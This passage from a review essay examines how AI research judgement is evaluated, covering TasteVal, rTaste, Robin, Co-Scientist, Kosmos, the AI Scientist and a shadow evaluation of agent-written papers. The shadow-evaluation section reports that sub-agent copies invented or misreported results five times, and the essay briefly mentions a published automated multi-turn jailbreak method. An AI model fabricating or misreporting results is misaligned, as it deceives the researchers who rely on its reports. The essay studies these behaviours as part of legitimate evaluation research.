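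An agent has to choose between experiments only when it has too few trials to run them all. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), Claude Opus 5 chose which wells of a laboratory plate to measure, and a simulated instrument returned previously recorded results. With a small budget of measurements, the agent picked wells it expected to be informative and usually found the best one around its seventh measurement, compared with an average of 14.5 for random order. With a large budget, it measured nearly every well. The experiment covered one plate with at most three runs per budget, and random order is an easy standard to beat, but the results show that a test with a large budget can fail to reveal good judgement.

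Running many trials also produces some lucky results. METR (2026) set agents to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The best times recorded by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 kept improving during their runs, but when METR timed their final programs again, neither was faster than the starting point, because the agents had selected programs that ran faster only by chance. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did find real improvements. TasteVal guards against this problem with its hidden test set, though the models still handled noise less well than people did. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, while the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that.

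METR estimated that on NanoGPT, agents stopped being better value than people at a budget of $3,000 or less. On the four TasteVal tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn plot scores against spending, Opus 5.5 did better than the experts for less money. The results may differ because Opus 5.5 is a newer model. They may also differ because people had been improving NanoGPT for almost two years, so many of the easy gains were gone, while nobody had worked on the TasteVal tasks before.

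Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 final submissions by how new their ideas were. Most submissions from the more efficient runs combined published techniques, a few changed the structure of one, and none contained an invented component. The experts didn't invent any components either. Of their submissions, 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined known components and 8% modified one. Forty GPU hours on a defined problem may leave little room for invention, so the test is weak evidence about whether models could have a deep new idea.

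Ordinary ideas can still produce large gains. In an earlier analysis, METR (2026) sorted 77 NanoGPT records by how obvious the idea behind each one was. Shallow and moderately difficult ideas accounted for about 21-fold of a 31-fold speed-up. Choosing quickly among known techniques is therefore a useful part of research judgement, though it isn't what people usually mean by a scientist's taste.

### What a fixed problem leaves out

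The Researcher in TasteVal never has to decide whether a problem is worth solving, and it can find out within minutes whether a solution works. To see how much the clear score helped, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the validation data and the scoring method on four tasks. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had worked with the score, so the comparison with them is also unfair to the models.

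Most research offers much less feedback than even this version. After a migraine trial, it may take years to learn that the researchers measured the wrong outcome. A model that improves by quickly correcting its mistakes might do much worse when it has only one attempt.

The human baseline also relies on only three experts per task on average. Their results varied widely, so the best attempt from a larger group would probably have been better. The experts were also new to working through a Coder, and the monitor rejected about six of their proposals per run, mostly for missing details, compared with one every two runs for Opus 5.5. Rejected proposals used no GPU time, so this probably had only a small effect on the multiplier. A more important limitation is that no expert could use an AI assistant to design experiments, as many researchers now do.

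Keeping the tasks secret makes contamination unlikely, but it prevents other researchers from checking whether the tasks reward good judgement or some narrower skill. Readers have to rely on the one sample task and Jaffe and Sherburn's description of the rest.

### rTaste: choosing before any results

Kanke tested an earlier step, in which an agent reads a paper and decides what to investigate. Six models each read seven papers on language processing from August and September 2026, along with the papers' code. For each paper, a model worked once as a single researcher and once as a team of separate copies that drafted, criticised and merged proposals.

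In each attempt, the agent proposed five "minimum viable experiments", small tests meant to show whether an idea deserves a larger study. For each experiment, it registered a possible event, such as one method beating another by more than five percentage points, and then gave the probability of that event. It also ranked the five experiments by how worthwhile they were. The provider refused the request in one of the 84 attempts, which left 415 experiments.

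Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol then tried to run all of them, each within 45 minutes on one GPU. Kanke could therefore see how the agents' least favoured experiments turned out, which is impossible when an agent runs only its favourites. Three LLM auditors judged whether each experiment followed its plan and produced valid evidence, and rated its research value from 0 to 3. Two other LLM judges searched the literature for similar work.

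#### What the agents proposed

Of the 415 experiments, 194 (47%) were sound, valuable and new. About three in five experiments from the four larger models met all three criteria, compared with about one in five from the two smaller models. Teams produced 0.71 more such experiments per five than single researchers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.10 to 1.52, so the difference could be due to chance.

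Few of the experiments were surprising. Kanke asked each model to list ten follow-ups from the paper alone, and 44% of the experiments matched something on these lists. For one paper, all eight attempts by the larger models began with the same check of a mathematical argument in the appendix. Reviewers judged that only 5% of the experiments opened a new direction, and that 73 of the 194 good ones went beyond the paper and were not obvious. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two thirds of all the experiments, good or not, that met both of these criteria, while Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 stayed closer to the papers.

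Language models assigned all of these labels. The auditors did well on a small check with planted defects, flagging eight of ten altered experiments and none of the ten originals. Novelty was harder to judge. GPT-6.1 Sol found equivalent or very similar earlier work for 117 of the experiments and Opus 5.5 for only 28, so the number of experiments counted as new depends heavily on which model does the search.

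#### What the agents expected

The agents' forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.192. Giving every event the average rate from the other papers would have scored worse, at 0.240. The agents therefore had some ability to predict how their experiments would turn out, unlike the SciPredict models, whose confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy.

The agents' extra research did not measurably help their forecasts. A fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the five plans, made forecasts that were about as good, with a difference in Brier score of 0.006 (95% confidence interval −0.021 to 0.009). Averaging the forecasts of all six models, also from only the paper and plans, gave a slightly better score of 0.179. Kanke notes that the plans had to be detailed enough for someone else to carry out, so the agents may have included most of what they knew.

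An experiment can still be informative when its event does not occur. Half of the sound experiments whose event did not occur gave informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis. In another case, four agents tested the same idea about prediction errors, and all four results supported it. The event occurred for the three agents that had set the threshold at five percentage points, but not for the fourth, which had set it at eight. Rewarding agents for correctly predicting success might therefore encourage them to set easy thresholds.

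#### What the agents chose

The agent's top choice was the experiment the auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment the agent had written down first was the most valued almost as often, with a difference of three percentage points (95% confidence interval −8 to 15). The top choice was also no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

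Kanke concludes that there is little evidence that the rankings improve the choice of experiment. This is fair, but the order in which an agent writes its experiments is not a neutral standard, because the agent may write its best idea first. Its taste would then already show in the order, leaving little for the ranking to add. However, the experiments written first were also the most obvious, with 61% of first experiments appearing on a list of obvious follow-ups, compared with 35% of fifth experiments.

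The auditors' preferences are also a problem. They judged value after seeing the results, and they ranked experiments higher when the registered event had occurred. They also favoured obvious follow-ups. Two of the three auditors were models that had proposed experiments, so some of the agreement between agents and auditors may reflect shared habits. No human researchers chose among the same experiments, so we don't know whether a person would have done better than 38%. The agents also knew that all five experiments would run, which gave them little reason to think hard about the order.

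### Picking well without predicting well

Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra took both tests. In TasteVal, they matched or beat experts at improving a score over 40 GPU hours, but in rTaste, their rankings of new experiments were barely better than the order in which they had written them. These results are compatible because TasteVal lets a model learn from each experiment before it picks the next, so a bad first choice might waste only an hour or two of computing. In rTaste, the models had to rank every experiment before seeing any results, and they had no score to aim for.

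Jaffe and Sherburn also directly asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the TasteVal runs, given the earlier experiments and scores from the same run. They measured errors relative to the usual change between one score and the next. Assuming that the score would not change gave an error of 0.61, while even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21 because of random variation. The newest models' errors are about halfway between these two figures. These models can therefore partly predict an experiment's result from earlier ones, but they still need to run the experiment.

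Better prediction probably leads to better choices. Wang and colleagues had models predict the gains from 16 candidate experiments and selected the three with the highest predictions. Giving the models knowledge from earlier research cut regret, the shortfall from the best available choice, by 58% when the knowledge came from the same research setting and by 52% when it came from other settings. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, and it often began to write down numerical predictions and rules for stopping early. Its compute efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so the increase may have been due to chance.

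A researcher has to choose a question, spend money on it and decide when to give up, and neither test covers all of this. Kanke proposes giving agents a fixed budget to divide among their own experiments, letting them change their plans after the first results, and giving human researchers the same budget for comparison.

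## Carrying out the ideas and hypotheses that AI proposes

Each experiment in Kanke's rTaste took at most 45 minutes, but most research ideas take months to carry out, so people usually rate the written proposals instead. Suppose an assistant proposes a wristband that detects the first signs of a migraine, so that patients can take the drug before the pain starts. Reviewers may find this new and exciting. Then a team builds and tests the wristband, and finds that half the patients stop wearing it, it misses most attacks, and patients who take the drug when the pain starts do just as well. The reviewers had only the proposal, so they had to guess how the wristband would perform, and it is easy to assume that an attractive idea will work.

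### The same ideas before and after execution

Two Stanford studies measured how much ratings of research ideas change once someone has carried the ideas out. The first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), compared ideas from an AI agent with ideas from 49 researchers in natural language processing (the branch of AI that deals with text). According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the agent looked up related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas on each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Seventy-nine reviewers, who did not know which ideas came from the agent, judged its ideas more novel than the human ones but slightly less feasible. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so this result is now mainly of historical interest.

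The follow-up is more useful today because its design would work with any model. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned each researcher an idea on one of their preferred topics. Forty-three researchers finished, 19 with a human idea and 24 with an AI idea. They spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, again without knowing where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects. The table shows the average scores on a scale of 1 to 10. Before execution, "effectiveness" means how well reviewers expected the method to work.

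| Rating | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points more than the human ideas' scores on all four ratings, and each difference is statistically significant. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores than the human ones, but with only 43 projects this gap could be due to chance. The gap looks significant for every rating except novelty if each review counts as a separate data point, but the four or five reviews of the same project are not independent. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but it doesn't establish that they were worse than the human ideas.

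The reviewers' comments suggest why. Before execution, many reviewers scored the ideas on the assumption that the experiments would succeed. One wrote that an AI idea would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". After execution, almost all reviewers considered the actual results, and some AI methods had barely beaten a simple alternative. Reviewers also noticed problems that had not been apparent in the proposals, such as missing comparisons with earlier methods, unsuitable metrics and high computing costs.

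Some AI ideas also depended on experiments that were too expensive. One proposed having native speakers and cultural experts rate a model's answers, which a reviewer had praised as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used an LLM judge instead, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human ratings. Researchers made the same kind of change to six of the AI ideas and none of the human ones. Marking an idea down for this seems fair, even though someone else made the cut, because the instructions had asked for ideas that could be carried out within three months. The gap remained when Si and colleagues left these six projects out.

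Careless work on the AI ideas is an unlikely explanation. The researchers spent less time on them (94 hours, compared with 113 for human ideas), but reviewers rated the two sets of projects almost equally for code quality and for how closely they followed the original idea. The agent's method of choosing ideas may have contributed more. Unlike the people who wrote the human ideas, the agent picked the few that looked best out of thousands, and this kind of selection tends to keep some ideas that look better than they are.

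The early ratings were also poor at predicting which ideas would do well. They mostly correlated weakly with the later ratings, and for excitement about AI ideas the correlation was moderately negative. This is a reason to be cautious about any test that relies on opinions of unexecuted proposals, including the expert review in *IdeaTaste*. But all the ideas in Si's studies were about ways of prompting language models, and experts may be better at judging proposals in fields with more settled theory.

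### What one confirmed hypothesis shows

Carrying out an idea in biology or medicine often takes weeks of laboratory work, and earlier studies usually tested only one or two AI-generated ideas. How much a single success shows depends on how many ideas the laboratory tried and how often such ideas work anyway.

Suppose an assistant suggests existing drugs that might calm the nerve cells involved in migraine, and a laboratory tests them on cells in a dish. A drug that passes is a hit. If 10% of drugs picked at random from the pharmacy shelf would pass, the chance of at least one hit among n random drugs is:

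1 − (1 − 0.10)ⁿ

If 10% of random drugs would pass a test, the chance that at least one passes is 65% for ten random drugs and 88% for twenty. A laboratory that tests ten of the assistant's suggestions and reports one success has therefore done no better than random picks would do most of the time. If only 1% of random drugs would pass, the chance of at least one success among ten falls to about 10%, and the same result is much more impressive.

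The table compares a good assistant, whose suggestions pass 30% of the time, with a useless one, whose suggestions pass 10% of the time. The last column shows the first probability divided by the second. A value above 1 is evidence that the assistant is good rather than useless.

| Laboratory's report | Probability with a good assistant | Probability with a useless assistant | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
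| "We tested one drug and it worked" | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| "At least one of ten drugs worked" | 97% | 65% | 1.5 |
| "Exactly one of ten drugs worked" | 12% | 39% | 0.3 |

In all three cases, the laboratory has a drug that passed. This is moderate evidence that the assistant is good in the first case, weak evidence in the second, and evidence against the assistant in the third. The drug may be equally valuable to patients in each case, so even a real discovery can be weak evidence about the assistant's judgement.

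The most direct way to learn the usual hit rate is to test other drugs, chosen at random or by a specialist, in the same experiment. This takes more drugs than most laboratories try. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between hit rates of 30% and 10%, a laboratory would need about 62 drugs in each group.

### Who chose the hypotheses, and how many failed

Robin, a system from the non-profit FutureHouse, comes closest to having a countable hit rate. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) used the system to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin's agents reviewed 151 papers, proposed ten possible disease mechanisms and a laboratory test for each, and ranked them. The top choice concerned the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells that engulfs debris from the light-sensing cells. Robin then drew on about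 400 papers to suggest 30 existing drugs that might make this layer engulf more of it. People ran the experiments, and another agent, Finch, analysed the data.

A language model ranked the drugs, following instructions that FutureHouse had derived from experts' choices. On average, about seven of its top ten drugs were also in the experts' top ten. When experts saw the same pair of drugs twice, they made the same choice only 61% of the time, so their ranking was rather unstable. The model made the same choice 88% of the time.

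In the first round, the researchers tested the five highest-ranked candidates, and a laboratory chemical called Y-27632 worked. Robin used the data to propose more drugs, and the researchers tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, a glaucoma drug that blocks the same enzyme as Y-27632, ROCK. That makes 15 tests, but FutureHouse's announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), reports ten in the first round, which would bring the total to 20. The preprint's list of compounds also amounts to 20 treatments. The journal version, *A multi-agent system for automating scientific discovery* (2026), adds another hit, KL001, an experimental drug that acts on the cells' daily rhythm. If these three were the only hits, Robin's hit rate was 15% (3 of 20) or 20% (3 of 15).

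Nobody knows whether that is good, because the experiment had no comparison group. FutureHouse could have tested random approved drugs and an eye specialist's choices on the same plates, with coded labels. Ripasudil's success is also less surprising because Y-27632 had already worked, so a fair comparison for the second round would be the choices of a specialist who had seen the first results. Learning from a result is part of scientific judgement, but trying another drug of the same type is an obvious next step.

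The size of the effect was uncertain too. In the preprint, Finch found that ripasudil increased engulfing 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the data found 1.75-fold. A later account of the work gives 1.89-fold for Finch, much closer to the human figure. The experiment also measured engulfing with coated beads instead of the retinal debris Robin had suggested, because beads were easier to obtain. The journal version strengthens the finding with a test in human cells taken from the retina, but no patient with the disease has yet received the drug as part of this work.

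Google's Co-Scientist has a more complicated selection process. Several agents propose hypotheses, criticise and revise them, and rank them in tournaments. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2026), which *Nature* published in the same week as the Robin paper, reports that the system helped to find existing drugs and drug combinations that worked against acute myeloid leukaemia in laboratory cells. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that expert scientists guided this work and decided which experiments had priority.

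This is a sensible way to use an assistant, but it makes the assistant's own contribution hard to measure. Suppose Co-Scientist lists 30 drugs, of which three would work, and experts choose five for testing, including all three. The laboratory then reports a hit rate of 60%, although the rate for the full list is 10%. To separate the assistant's contribution from the experts', the experts would also have to choose from a list that did not come from the AI, and the laboratory would have to test some of the drugs they had rejected. Google DeepMind (2026) describes further collaborations on plant immunity, liver disease and drug-resistant bacteria. These show that scientists find the system worth using, but because the developer selected them, they can't be used to determine how many suggestions failed.

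Even a well-measured hit rate would apply only to the kind of hypothesis tested. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) notes that both *Nature* papers present only biological data and mostly simple hypotheses of the form "this drug will work for that". *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) makes the related criticism that people can mistake a test-ready hypothesis for a broader discovery.

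### Whether the answer was already in print

The best-known result from Co-Scientist required no new experiment, because José Penadés and Tiago Costa at Imperial College London had already spent years working out how certain virus-like elements without tails of their own get their DNA into many species of bacteria. Before publishing the answer, they asked Co-Scientist the same question. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) reports that Co-Scientist proposed the mechanism the researchers had found, in which the elements borrow tails from a range of viruses. Costa called the main hypothesis "a mirror of the experimental results", according to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025).

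Using an unpublished result protects against contamination, but the model could still have read much of the background. Penadés's group had reported in 2023 that these elements spread by taking viral tails, so the remaining step was to propose that they use tails from viruses of different species. That is a smaller step than solving the problem from scratch, but the researchers who knew the earlier work still found the match surprising.

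The test also covers only one question, and the people who chose and worded it knew the answer. A stronger test would collect, say, 20 questions whose answers laboratories had found but not yet published, and put them to Co-Scientist, an ordinary language model and biologists from neighbouring fields. Researchers could then count the failures and see whether Co-Scientist's agents and tournaments add anything to the underlying model.

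Parts of Robin's answer had also already been published. Its literature search included a paper showing that Y-27632 helps sluggish retinal pigment cells engulf more, and other researchers had suggested ROCK inhibitors for the wet form of macular degeneration. Two papers from 2020 studied ripasudil itself. *Ripasudil alleviated the inflammation of RPE cells by targeting the miR-136-5p/ROCK/NLRP3 pathway* tested the drug in retinal pigment cells and was partly motivated by macular degeneration. In *Ripasudil in a Model of Pigmentary Glaucoma*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2020) measured how the drug affected engulfing by cells from the eye's drainage system.

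None of these proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration as a way to increase engulfing, so FutureHouse's claim to be first can still be correct. The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* reports that when people called the idea "obvious in retrospect", FutureHouse's Andrew White replied that its value to patients mattered more. The team also accepted that it was not a bold leap. White's reply is a fair defence of the drug. The result is evidence that Robin has the judgement to connect published findings that nobody had combined for this disease, which is useful but easier than finding a new mechanism.

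A later study by another group, *RPE With ROCK-Mediated Epithelial-Mesenchymal Transition as a Key Contributor of Subretinal Fibrosis* (2026), found that ripasudil restored the normal shape of human retinal pigment cells and the contacts between them. The study was about scarring under the retina, so it supports the idea that the drug affects these cells but doesn't replicate Robin's finding.

### A comparison with one scientist's choices

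One laboratory test of Co-Scientist did compare its suggestions with a human's. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) looked for drugs against liver scarring. They asked the system how changes in the way cells package and mark their DNA might contribute to scarring, and it suggested blocking three proteins involved in that packaging and marking. Gary Peltz, one of the paper's authors, read the literature and chose two other targets. The team then tested drugs against all five targets in tiny liver-like structures grown from human stem cells.

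| Chosen by | Target | Drugs tested | Reduced scarring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist | HDAC | 1 | Yes |
| Co-Scientist | BRD4 | 3 | Yes, all three |
| Co-Scientist | DNMT1 | 1 | No, and it was toxic |
| Scientist | EZH2 | 1 | No |
| Scientist | SMARCA2/4 | 1 | No |

Two of the system's three targets worked, and neither of the scientist's two did. This is encouraging, but if two of the five targets were going to work whoever chose them, both would be among the system's three by chance in 3 out of 10 cases. Counting drugs instead of targets makes the result look stronger (four out of five against none out of two), but three of the four successful drugs block the same protein.

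The comparison was also informal. One scientist made all the human choices while working with the system's developers, several of whom are co-authors. The choices were at least reasonable, since drugs against EZH2 had reduced liver scarring in two mouse models. Ding and colleagues had already proposed one of the system's successful targets, BRD4, for liver fibrosis in 2015. A larger trial could test ten targets from each of ten liver specialists, ten from the AI, and some picked at random, with the tests run by people who did not know the source of each target.

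### Checking a report statement by statement

An assistant that writes long reports makes many claims, and confirming one discovery shows little about the rest. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, therefore had experts check individual statements. Kosmos is a system from Edison Scientific, whose team includes several of Robin's developers. A scientist gives it a dataset and a research aim. It then works for up to 12 hours, running analyses and reading about 1,500 papers, and writes three or four reports.

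The team took 102 statements from three reports it considered representative. Experts tried to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature, without seeing Kosmos's code or citations. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of statement | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
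| Claim from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Synthesis statements were the weakest part of the overall result, with experts able to support only about 58% of them. These statements interpret what the data and literature mean together, which requires the most scientific judgement. There were only 19 of them, so the true share is quite uncertain (95% confidence interval about 36% to 77%). Errors also become more likely when a conclusion depends on several statements. If it depends on two analyses and one synthesis, and mistakes occur independently, the chance that all three are right is 0.855 × 0.855 × 0.579, or about 42%.

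Mitchener and colleagues also present seven discoveries, each from a different run and each supported by an expert's own analysis. Three reproduce earlier findings by other researchers, whose manuscripts Kosmos did not open during its runs. The other four contribute something new, although two of these add support to existing discoveries. Seven runs would normally produce 21 to 28 reports, so the seven discoveries are a selection and don't show how many of the other findings would hold up.

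In the first example, Kosmos received data on chemicals in the brains of cooled mice and concluded, as the original researchers had, that the brain was recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA to save energy. For the 15 most affected chemicals, its estimates of the change almost exactly matched the researchers' own. This confirms that Kosmos calculated correctly, but because both used the same data, it isn't independent evidence for the biology. Kosmos also ruled out that the brain was making new building blocks. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that the data could not settle this, because the measurements recorded how much of each chemical was present and not how fast the brain was producing it.

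To compare Kosmos with a human, evaluators could give an experienced analyst the same dataset and aim, then have experts check both reports without knowing who wrote them. As another control, they could shuffle the labels in the data, so that "cooled" and "warm" mice no longer differed systematically, and count how many discoveries Kosmos still reported. The academic groups that worked with the system estimated that one full run was equivalent to about six months of their own research. This measures the effort they would have needed to reach the findings, not how many of the findings are true.

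## Whole projects graded by people who know the question

A report can pass a statement-by-statement check and still describe poor research. Suppose an assistant gets a week to find out why the migraine drug helps some patients but not others. It runs twenty analyses correctly and describes them accurately, but none could have answered the question. To notice this, a grader has to judge the whole project, including whether the evidence was strong enough and whether the assistant should have tried something else. Developers have mostly left this judgement to conference reviewers. A newer method gives it to researchers who have spent months on the same question.

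### Blind peer review

The best-known AI-written papers in peer review came from the AI Scientist, a system led by the Tokyo company Sakana AI. As Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, the system uses a language model to propose ideas and drop those that closely resemble published work. It then tries several versions of an experiment, keeps the best one and builds further versions from it. Finally, it writes a paper and reviews it.

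With the organisers' permission, the team sent three of these papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop on disappointing results in deep learning. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI, but not which ones. One of the three, about a technique that was supposed to help neural networks generalise, got scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it above the average acceptance threshold. The team withdrew it, as planned. The other two, on mislabelled data and on detecting pests, scored below the threshold. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) had already reported the same three submissions, so the *Nature* paper of March 2026 doesn't add a second test.

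The workshop accepted 70% of its papers. At that rate, at least one of three ordinary submissions would get in 97% of the time, so a single acceptance is not much of an achievement. The main conference accepted only 32%, and the team's own researchers thought none of the three papers was good enough for it. People had also picked the most promising outputs at each stage.

Another system has met a higher standard. The company Intology reported that its system Zochi got a paper into the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing, according to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Zochi's paper presents an automated way to get past a chatbot's safeguards over several turns of conversation. People helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and answer the reviewers.

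Kirgis and colleagues object that an acceptance is weak evidence of how reliably a system produces good research. Generating papers is cheap, so a developer can submit many and announce only the one that gets in, like a laboratory that tests twenty drugs and reports one hit. Lu and colleagues avoided this by stating that they had made three submissions to one venue. Reviewers also have only a few hours, often work outside their speciality, and don't have to check every line. The NeurIPS experiments showed how much their decisions depend on who reads the paper. One clear advantage of blind review is that reviewers can't mark a paper down because an AI wrote it.

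AI reviewers are a doubtful replacement for human ones. Lu and colleagues built one and used it to show that the AI Scientist's papers improve with newer models. On papers from 2025, it matched the conference's decisions about as well as one human committee matches another, with a balanced accuracy of 66% (the average of its accuracy on accepted papers and on rejected ones). But it erred towards accepting papers, while the human committee erred towards rejecting them. The AI reviewer accepted 52% of the papers the conference had rejected, whereas a second human committee accepted 17% of those the first had rejected. A reviewer this lenient can show that papers are improving, but not that they are good enough.

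Newer AI reviewers are at least less generous. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes two that reviewed five papers by agents that chose their own questions. The reviewers gave the papers average scores of 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness but 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty, and rated most of them suitable for a workshop at best.

### How a shadow evaluation works

Kirgis and colleagues wanted graders who knew the subject better than a conference reviewer does. In their "shadow evaluation", an agent works on the central question of a paper that is not yet public, so it can't look up the answer or remember it from training. The paper's authors then grade the result as they would a conference submission. They already know which approaches tend to fail and what evidence the question requires.

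The team used two papers that their authors had submitted to NeurIPS 2026:

- **The Personas paper**, which involved researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, asks whether a chatbot's personality breaks down into separate traits that a developer can control by changing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.
- **The TabPFN paper**, led from the University of Toronto, is about models that make predictions from tables, such as patient records. These models can become less accurate without any warning when new patients differ from earlier ones. The agent had to design an alarm that responds to a real loss of accuracy but ignores harmless changes, such as a laboratory switching units. The alarm also had to exploit something particular to this kind of model.

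The authors wrote out the questions without hinting at a promising approach and helped to set the budgets. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 on a scaffold called OpenClaw and had six days, $3,000 in model credits, separate GPU credits, and web access. It could hand work to copies of itself and check how much time and money it had left. It could also have its drafts reviewed by a copy that saw only the finished paper or by three outside AI tools.

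People stepped in three times, to fix a bug in the scaffold, to extend the five-day deadline by 24 hours, and to ask for a rewrite because the first versions were hard to follow.

### What the authors thought

Both authors rejected the agents' papers.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (1–4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (1–4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (1–4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (1–4) | 3 | 2 |
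| Overall (1–6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence (1–5) | 4 | 5 |

The agents handled the engineering well. They read large amounts of literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, the TabPFN agent traced the problem to a missing system directory and fixed it. This surprised the team's collaborators, most of whom had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors.

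The authors also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. They found a few of the results interesting. The Personas agent found that training a model to adopt the style of a misbehaving AI did not make it misbehave more broadly, contrary to expectations from earlier work. The TabPFN agent's alarm beat two published methods on artificial data, though its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 on real data (0.5 is chance).

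Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make their papers look better. The Personas agent ran a fair comparison with a rival method, and the result overturned the agent's main claim. Copies working under the main agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agents caught all five.

### Five ways the projects failed

The team spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs and identified five recurring failures. The most serious was poor judgement about what counts as a publishable result. The TabPFN agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none gave a useful alarm, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The Personas agent studied five traits it had picked by hand, including "cheerful" and "verbose". It trained the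 model on text full of words typical of these traits, then measured the traits mainly by counting such words.

These weak tests also led the agents to drop good ideas too early. In a migraine trial with 20 patients per group, a drug that raised the share of patients who improve from 40% to 60% would fail to reach statistical significance about three times out of four. A researcher who abandoned every drug that failed one such trial would discard most of the drugs that work. The agents started with their most ambitious hypotheses, so they ended up with their least interesting ones. The older agents that Ríos-García and colleagues studied had roughly the opposite fault, usually holding on to a belief after evidence had refuted it.

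Backtracking was another weakness. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours. It had more than a hundred hours left, enough to start again with better data, but spent them on a paper arguing that the approach could not work. The assignment may have encouraged this, because the agent had to submit a paper and couldn't report that it had failed. Even so, a person could have used the remaining days to look for another approach.

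The agents also managed their resources badly. The Personas agent planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours. It got some promising results from the first, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. It used just over a third of its model credits in total, and the TabPFN agent used about 40%. One of the two declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they were trained on text by people, who work far more slowly.

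Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. Each had a paid credit for refine.ink, the strongest of the outside review tools, but only one used it. Both papers ran onto a tenth page although the limit was nine, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

### Good criticism, little change

The remaining failure was a lack of creativity in responding to criticism. The agents' AI reviewers had raised many of the objections that the authors later made:

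| Author's objection | The agent's own AI review |
|---|---|
| The five personality traits look hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and the friendliest possible case |
| Counting typical words may be a circular measure | A fixed word list may measure the topic instead of the trait |
| A few failed signals don't prove that none can work | Six hand-designed statistics don't establish that there is no advantage |
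| The agent rewrote a rival method whose code was public | Beating one's own weaker version is not beating the released code |

Across fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never accepted a paper. The agents responded mostly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, noticed that whenever the agent gave up a hypothesis, it moved on to a more limited and duller one. A caveat is the right response to a small limitation, but when the objection is that the data can't answer the question, adding one makes the paper more honest and still leaves the question unanswered.

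The reviews may have contributed, because they listed the most damaging problems next to many minor ones and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited its verdict in their final reports. The Personas agent did eventually spend nine hours of its extension testing another method. When this failed, it recorded the negative result and stopped.

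Kirgis and colleagues see signs that models can judge research well but fail to act on their judgement. However, they point out that a reviewer that rejects everything would also have rejected these two papers. To find out whether the AI reviewer can recognise good work, they would have to show it some, such as the authors' own papers. The AI reviewer was also milder than the authors, mostly returning a "weak reject", which may have made small revisions look sufficient.

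### How much two papers can show

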